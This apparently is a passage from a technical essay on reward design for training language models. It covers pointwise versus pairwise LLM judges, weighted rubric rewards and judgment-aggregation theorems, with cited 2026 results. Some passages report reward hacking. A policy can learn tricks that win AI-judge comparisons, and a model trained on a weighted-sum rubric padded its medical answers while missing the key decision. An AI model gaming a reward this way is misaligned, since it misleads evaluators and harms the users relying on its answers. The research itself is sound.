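In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) had two AI judges evaluate six replies to each of 300 requests for advice on Reddit. The judges assessed how soothing or challenging each reply was and how well it supported the person's own realistic choice. In one format, they scored each reply separately. In the other, they said how far it differed from a human's reply, for example whether it was somewhat or clearly harsher.

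The two judges agreed on which of two replies ranked higher 87.7% of the time with the human reply as a reference, and 74.6% without it. The correlation between their judgements of replies to the same request was 0.71 with the reference and 0.36 without. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the number of judgements to average in order to raise a correlation from r to R:

k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R)).

To reach 0.8, a developer would need about seven separate scores per reply but only 1.6 comparisons. Each comparison already averaged two presentations in opposite orders, which may explain part of the difference.

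The advantage in accuracy was smaller. Comparisons matched the majority of human rankings 73% of the time, and separate scores did so 63–69% of the time. Separate scores for general quality were already fairly reliable, with correlations between judges of 0.59 for replies from one model and 0.78 for replies from different models. This is possibly in part because the quality score averaged five ratings, such as honesty and potential harm, which cancels some noise. "How soothing is this?" may also be harder to answer without something to compare with.

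The judges gave numbers in both formats, so what helped was the second reply rather than a forced choice.

### What happens in training

If every answer to a prompt gets the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that prompt, and both formats can cause this.

In *QUEST*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) had trouble with both scores and comparisons while training models to write research reports. They first had a judge mark each report on its own, using three levels for each criterion. The total was close to the maximum about half the time. They then had the judge compare each report with one from a stronger model and declare a win, tie or loss. The reports from the model being trained nearly always lost, so its rewards fell to almost zero.

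In the final design, the judge sees both reports and gives each one 0 to 10 on every criterion. The reward depends on the policy's share of the combined score. If its report scores 0.72 and the reference 0.80, the share is 0.474, which earns a reward of 0.5. A report that scores 0.62 against the same reference has a share of 0.437 and earns 0.25. Both reports would have lost under the previous rule. Because the final design added both a finer scale and a second report, we can't tell how much each change helped.

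In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) come closer to a controlled test. They trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B on ordinary chat prompts and used a copy of the same model as the judge. The model being trained wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the judge scored them one at a time, in pairs or in threes. In the "pivot" version, the judge compared one randomly chosen answer with each of the others.

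| Judge sees | Judgements per prompt | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard 2.0, hard prompts | Arena-Hard 2.0, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 37.5% | 6.4% | 6.9% |
| One answer | 8 | 40.1% | 5.3% | 12.4% |
| Pivot and one other | 14 | 41.0% | 6.3% | 13.9% |
| Every pair | 56 | 43.9% | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| Every set of three | 56 | 42.0% | 10.1% | 13.1% |

(The judge saw each pair in both orders, so the 28 possible pairs take 56 judgements.)

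Comparing every pair of answers gave better results than scoring each answer separately on all three tests, though the margins of error overlap on creative writing. It also used seven times as many judgements. The pivot version, which used fewer than twice as many judgements as separate scoring, gained only about one point on AlpacaEval and the hard prompts. Much of the improvement may therefore come from averaging more judgements. AI judges also decide the benchmark results by comparing answers, so a policy could do well by learning tricks that win comparisons.

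In other studies, the format made less difference than the choice of what to reward. Lin, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *To Reason or to Fabricate*, trained Qwen2.5 7B on maths and medical questions whose answers it had already seen. Using a reward model to score each piece of reasoning separately gave average accuracies of 52.8% in the maths experiment and 47.8% in the medical one. A pairwise method gave 53.4% and 49.9%. Rewarding correct answers alone did better than both, at 54.0% and 53.0%. The researchers' own method reached 55.5% and 55.4%. It is also pairwise, but it compares the model's reasoning with reasoning the model wrote after being told the answer. The choice of what to compare the reasoning with mattered more than the use of pairs. The methods also differed in other ways, so the small gap between the first two doesn't isolate the effect of the format.

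Kumar and colleagues' training results are similar. Comparisons had a large advantage over separate scores in agreement between judges, but only a modest one in training. The researchers measured how often the policy took an approach that suited the situation, such as challenging someone in denial. This rose from 23.6% before training to 30.1% with separate scores and 32.2% with comparisons, a difference not much larger than the variation between repeated runs. Comparisons had a clearer advantage on honesty, which rose by 0.50 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.31 for separate scores. But a policy rewarded with separate scores for general quality gained more on honesty (0.64 points) and reached 31.4% on approach.

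### Cost

Comparing every pair of n answers takes n(n − 1)/2 judgements, while scoring each answer takes only n, and each comparison requires reading two answers instead of one. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* therefore recommends comparing only some pairs and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to place all the items on one scale.

Shah and colleagues also show that the choice of pairs affects the error. Suppose 16 answers are close in quality and each comparison is equally noisy. If a judge compares them in a circle, each with its two neighbours, opposite answers are eight steps apart in both directions. The variance adds up over the eight steps and is halved by averaging the two routes, so the estimated gap has four times the variance of a single comparison. This is less of a problem for Nemotron 3 Nano's circle, because its judge also scores each answer.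 If the judge instead compares every answer with the same pivot, any two others are two steps apart, and the estimated gap has only twice the variance of a single comparison, with one comparison fewer than the circle. Comparing all pairs reduces the variance to one eighth of a single comparison's. One risk of using a pivot is that it may be much better than the other answers and beat them all, as the reference reports did in *QUEST*.

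A developer could instead spend the extra money on scoring each answer several times. This works only if the judge makes different errors each time, and Li and Hai found that a model asked the same question again mostly repeats its mistakes. Comparing an answer with several other answers at least varies the judge's input.

### Learning from comparisons, then giving scores

A developer can train a judge on comparisons and then have it score answers one at a time, as *RUBRIC-ARROW* does. Each new judgement then takes little computation. Comparisons only show which answer is better, so the judge still has to learn where the scale begins and ends.

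In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) measured this for six yes-or-no criteria, such as whether an answer contains invented facts. For each labelled answer, an AI model wrote a counterpart that should receive the opposite label but was otherwise as similar as possible. A second model checked the pair in both orders. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on single answers, on pairs, or on both, and tested it only on single answers.

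| Training | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 74.5 |
| Pairs only | 75.9 |
| Single answers only | 87.9 |
| Both | 90.4 |

(Macro-F1 measures accuracy with equal weight on both labels.)

Training on pairs alone barely helped, because a judge can learn which answer has more invented facts without learning how many are too many. Adding pairs to the labels gave a further 2.5 points, though the combined training set was also larger. Pairs of similar answers are useful here because they show which feature changes the label, whereas unrelated answers differ in many ways.

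The Bradley–Terry loss can distort a judge's scores. *Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to score AI-generated images and found that this kind of objective pushed the scores towards the two ends of the scale. As with rewards fitted to majority labels, widening the gap between two scores always improves the objective a little, even when the order is already right. The paper instead rewards a score for being on the correct side of the other image's average score by more than a set margin. Widening the gap further earns no extra reward, so a slightly better image can keep a slightly better score.

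### Choosing a format

Comparisons are most useful when the differences in quality between answers are small but real, when raters have no clear idea of what a score of 7 means, and when the answers under test are compared with others of about the same quality. They are a poor choice when style can sway the judge, especially if the policy can learn to exploit that bias.

Scoring answers separately works better than comparing them when a criterion has a definite threshold, when there are many answers per prompt, or when the developer needs to know whether any answer is acceptable. For example, comparing two dangerous answers about a drug dose still produces a winner, even though neither is acceptable. But scores are of little use if most of them are the same.

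If a developer can get two answers for each judgement, having the judge see both and score each one avoids some of these problems. The scores record how large the difference is, and both answers can score badly. But the judge still sees the answers side by side, and Tripathi and colleagues didn't test whether a confident tone influences these scores as much as it influences a forced choice. A developer could find out by repeating the study's rewriting test on a sample of the policy's own answers, and could check for ties at the same time.

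## Does judging by separate criteria solve the problem?

It is easier to decide whether a letter to a flatmate mentions the notice period than to score the whole letter. Many recent systems therefore split the judgement into criteria, ask an LLM judge for a verdict on each, and add up the weights of the criteria that an answer meets. *Rubrics as Rewards* gives the usual formula:

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ, summed over the criteria j,

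where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. In that paper, essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfalls have a weight of 0.9, which an answer earns by avoiding them.

Suppose a parent writes, "My baby has a fever. What should I do?"

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises urgent medical help if the baby is under three months old | 1.0 | Yes | No |
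| Explains how to take the baby's temperature | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Lists signs of dehydration | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Suggests light clothing | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Avoids recommending aspirin | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 0.53 | 0.72 |

Answer A earns 1.9 of the 3.6 available points and B earns 2.6, so B gets the higher reward despite leaving out the most important advice.

There is good evidence that criteria help judges. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, judges of every size were better at telling an answer approved by a medical practitioner from a deliberately altered copy when they had a rubric, and small judges improved most. The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on HealthBench. It scored 23.9% when trained on plain ratings from 1 to 10 and 32.0% when trained with rubrics. With a reference answer also available, the figures were 31.7% and 35.9%.

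In all these tests, however, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score. This version also did better overall than the weighted sum, so the results support using criteria more than adding up the verdicts. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for asking narrow questions. In seven of eight settings, its judges were less accurate when they assessed all the criteria at once instead of one at a time.

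### What the weights control

A hospital that disagrees with a rubric can read its weights and change them, which it can't do with the parameters of a reward model. But the weights don't fully determine how much each criterion counts. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's gain as the average score the judge gives to answers that meet it, minus the average for answers that don't. The criterion's influence is its weight multiplied by its gain.

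Suppose a judge passes 95% of the answers that state a dose and 5% of those that don't. The difference between these rates, 0.9, is the judge's gain on that criterion. If it also passes 65% of the answers with a reassuring tone and 35% of those without one, its gain on tone is 0.3. Even with equal weights, the dose then counts three times as much as the tone. Fan and colleagues, using a small model as the judge, found an average gain of 0.71 for yes-or-no verdicts, with a standard deviation of 0.37.

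They then used the correct labels to rescale the judge's scores to give every criterion the same gain. This made the results worse, partly because dividing by a small gain magnifies the noise in that criterion's scores. On one dataset, rescaling the judge's raw confidence scores lowered the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%. Unequal gains give more influence to criteria that the judge can assess well, much as weighting by accuracy does for raters, but they also depart from the developer's stated priorities. Fan and colleagues got better rankings by limiting how far any one criterion could separate two answers.

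### Majorities that contradict each other

Using several raters brings back the problem of combining their judgements. Suppose three raters judge whether an answer is accurate and whether it is safe, and agree that it is acceptable only if it is both.

| | Accurate | Safe | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Rater 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

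Each rater is consistent, but the majority verdicts contradict each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kornhauser and Sager wrote in 1986 about this problem in courts, and Philip Pettit later called its general form the discursive dilemma. Condorcet's cycle has the same structure, where the questions are "Is A better than B?", "Is B better than C?" and "Is A better than C?"

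A developer who takes a majority vote on each criterion will accept this answer, while one who takes a majority vote on the raters' overall verdicts will reject it. If the criteria have right answers, we can calculate which method makes fewer mistakes. Suppose there are nine raters, each with a 68% chance of being right on any given criterion, and all their errors are independent.

| | Vote on each criterion | Vote on the overall verdict |
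|---|---|---|
| Accepts an answer that is accurate and safe | 77% | 41% |
| Rejects an answer that is accurate but unsafe | 89% | 97% |

A single rater recognises that a good answer is both accurate and safe only 46% of the time (0.68 × 0.68), so a majority vote on the overall verdict tends to reject it, and a larger panel rejects it more often. Voting on each criterion is therefore better at recognising good answers, while voting on the overall verdict is better at stopping this kind of dangerous answer. If the raters disagree about how much risk is tolerable, these figures don't help, and the developer has to decide whether to follow the raters' judgements on each criterion or their overall verdicts.

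### List and Pettit's theorem

Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in *Aggregating sets of judgments* (2002) that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem applies when two or more raters judge two independent claims and also whether both are true. No rule for combining their judgements can satisfy all four of these conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule accepts every combination of consistent and complete judgements.
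- **Collective rationality:** the combined judgements are also consistent and complete.
- **Anonymity:** it doesn't matter which rater gave which judgements.
- **Systematicity:** the combined verdict on a claim depends only on the raters' verdicts on that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

The proof for three raters is short. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of raters who accept a claim matters. If two raters accept a claim, the third accepts its denial, and the rule must accept exactly one of the claim and its denial. So it either always accepts claims with two supporters and rejects those with one, or always does the reverse. In the table, "accurate" and "safe" have two supporters each, and "both" has one. The rule must therefore contradict itself, either by accepting "accurate" and "safe" but rejecting "both", or by rejecting "accurate" and "safe" but accepting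 "both".

A developer with a panel has to give up one of the four conditions.

If the raters' judgements follow a simple enough pattern, the rule doesn't need to handle every combination. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) identified one such pattern, unidimensional alignment, in which the raters can be placed in a line so that, for every claim, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. This happens if raters differ only in strictness, so that each passes everything a stricter rater passes. The majority's verdicts then match the middle rater's, so they are consistent if that rater's are.

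A developer could also leave some questions open by accepting a claim only if more than two thirds of raters support it. In this example, that rule prevents contradictions, but a panel of three would have to be unanimous and would reach no verdict on any of the claims in the table.

Voting on the criteria and deducing the overall verdict gives up systematicity, because the rule treats "acceptable" differently from the other claims. It also gives raters a reason to lie. Rater 3 thinks the answer is accurate but unsafe and wants the panel to reject it. If rater 3 falsely marks it inaccurate, only one vote for accuracy remains, and the panel rejects the answer. Giving up anonymity could mean letting one rater decide everything. A developer who uses a single LLM judge never faces the dilemma, but no other rater can outvote that judge's mistakes.

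Averaging the verdicts instead of taking a majority vote avoids a contradiction, because the result is a number rather than a yes or no. If the two criteria have equal weights, the raters' rewards for the answer in the table are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 0.67. Averaging the verdicts on each criterion first also gives 0.67. But the weighted sum doesn't reflect the rule that an acceptable answer must be both accurate and safe, so an answer that every rater considers accurate but dangerous still gets a reward of 0.5.

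### Criteria as voters

Even a single rater has to combine criteria that favour different answers. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, studied this by treating each criterion as a voter. They ranked language models rather than answers, using a benchmark that tests 23 models on 57 academic subjects. In formal logic, the three criteria of accuracy, speed and brevity produced Condorcet's cycle:

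| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Brevity | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

A search over sets of three criteria found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. Borda's rule avoids cycles, but under it, adding one model to the list reversed the order of two others in 44 subjects.

The 51 subjects are those where the search found at least one cycle, so the figure doesn't mean that most rankings are cyclic. Across 198,702 combinations of models, criteria and subjects, majority voting produced a consistent ranking 93.7% of the time, compared with 66.6% for random rankings. That rate would probably be lower with more varied criteria, because four of the six available were near-identical measures of accuracy.

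Gordienko and colleagues describe three patterns that guarantee a consistent majority ranking:

- **Single-peaked rankings:** the models fit on a line with one peak for each criterion, like the explanations of different lengths.
- **Group-separable rankings:** any set of models divides into two groups so that every criterion puts one group entirely above the other, although criteria may disagree about which group is better.
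- **Near-agreement:** no two criteria disagree about more than one pair of models.

The guarantees for single-peaked and group-separable rankings require an odd number of criteria. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to either pattern because each rules out some combinations of rankings. How often the patterns hold depends on how similar the criteria are.

| Three criteria used | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Consistent majority ranking |
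|---|---|---|---|
| Three measures of accuracy | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100% |
| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

A rubric that sets thoroughness against brevity and warmth probably resembles the bottom row more than the top. If none of the patterns holds, Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking the majority ranking directly, then looking for an option that beats all the others. If there isn't one, they suggest shortlisting the smallest group whose members all beat every option outside it.

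Rubric rewards don't produce cycles, because each answer gets a single number. With yes-or-no verdicts, majority voting over the criteria can't produce cycles either. The number of criteria that favour A over B, minus the number that favour B over A, equals the number A passes minus the number B passes.

With unequal weights, the developer must decide how much one criterion is worth compared with another. This resembles the comparison between people that Sen showed was necessary to escape Arrow's theorem. It is easier here because a developer can decide that safety matters twice as much as brevity, but can't simply decide that one rater cares twice as much as another. Raters may still disagree about the weights. The ten raters of replies about a father with dementia could agree on every criterion and still split seven to three over whether duty or health should weigh more. The rubric makes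 this disagreement easier to see but doesn't settle whose weights to use.

### When easy criteria offset a missed one

In the fever example, answer B made up for missing the essential criterion by meeting several easier ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows that training can teach a model to do this. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical prompts with a weighted sum and measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate, physician-written criteria for whether the answer gets the main decision right.

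| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, in groups that count only if all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with conditions that void them | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. The paper attributes this to the incentive the sum creates. Each criterion adds a fixed amount to the score however hard it is to meet, so reminding someone to drink water can add as much as correctly deciding whether they need an ambulance. If both criteria are in a group that counts only when every criterion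 is met, the reminder adds nothing unless the decision is also correct.

Changing how the criteria were combined recovered about a third of the loss, but every trained version still scored at least 17 points below the untrained model. The groups are still added together, so training still rewards longer answers. The effect depends on the subject, since the weighted sum increased appropriateness by 16 points in writing tasks. All these figures come from an LLM judge, not clinicians.

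Asking for one overall score worked about as well as rewriting the groups. However, the judge then sets the weight of each criterion, so developers can no longer inspect the weights.

Another solution is to make some criteria mandatory. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), an answer gets no reward if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Answer B would then get zero, while A would keep its 0.53. In *RUBAS* (2026), a paper on the safety of AI agents, if an agent breaks a strict rule in one dimension of the rubric, that whole dimension gets a penalty score.

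Mandatory criteria can leave the policy with less to learn from. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* put all the criteria into one group, about two thirds of the sets of sampled answers had the same reward for every answer in the set. A mandatory criterion also brings back the rule "acceptable only if both", so a developer with several raters must again choose whether they vote on the criteria or on the result.

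### More accurate verdicts don't always train better policies

Rating how well an answer meets each criterion produces fewer ties than judging only whether it does. Zhang and colleagues compared ratings from 0 to 10 with true-or-false verdicts in medicine and science. They trained two small policies, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, using each of two judges. They then tested each policy on two datasets per subject. Ratings gave the better average result in 10 of the 16 comparisons.

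This is weak evidence on its own, since ratings would come out ahead at least ten times out of sixteen with 23% probability if each result were a coin flip. Many of the differences were also small compared with the variation between repeated runs. The results are more interesting when separated by the two judges.

| Judge | Ratings were more accurate | Ratings trained the better policy |
|---|---|---|
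| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 3 of 4 settings | 3 of 8 comparisons |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion parameters | 0 of 4 settings | 7 of 8 comparisons |

With the larger judge, the less accurate format usually trained the better policy. This may be partly because the two accuracy figures don't measure quite the same thing. The study compared true-or-false verdicts with the majority vote of three stronger models, and ratings with those models' average rating.

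Accuracy and training results can diverge because training depends only on the gaps in reward between answers to the same prompt. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, all the sampled answers meet the first nine, and half of them fail the tenth. A judge that is right about the first nine but always passes the tenth is 95% accurate, yet it gives every answer the same reward. A judge that wrongly fails every answer on three of the first nine but is right about the rest is only 70% accurate, yet it ranks the answers perfectly.

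Zhang and colleagues suggest that ratings helped because they distinguished between more answers. True-or-false verdicts gave tied rewards to between 26% and 38% of answer pairs, and ratings reduced this share in all eight settings. But ties can't fully account for the results. When the smaller judge gave its verdict before its explanation instead of after, ties became more common in all four settings, yet the trained policies did better in all eight comparisons. Neither a judge's accuracy nor its tie rate reliably predicted how well training would go.

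These results may not carry over to the much larger models that companies deploy. In a further test with a 7-billion-parameter policy, ratings did better on three of four datasets, but the study reports only the highest score from each training run.

A judge can also become less useful during training. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *EvoRS* that a fixed rubric-based judge's scores bunched together as the policy improved, so they distinguished its answers less well. Their system revises the criteria and the scoring method every five training steps, and it produced better writing and role-play than the four other methods they tested. Adding a criterion isn't always enough. In one of their examples, an answer with unsupported statistics could still score highly under continuous scoring after they added a criterion against such claims. Deducting points for the fault penalised the answer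 more effectively.
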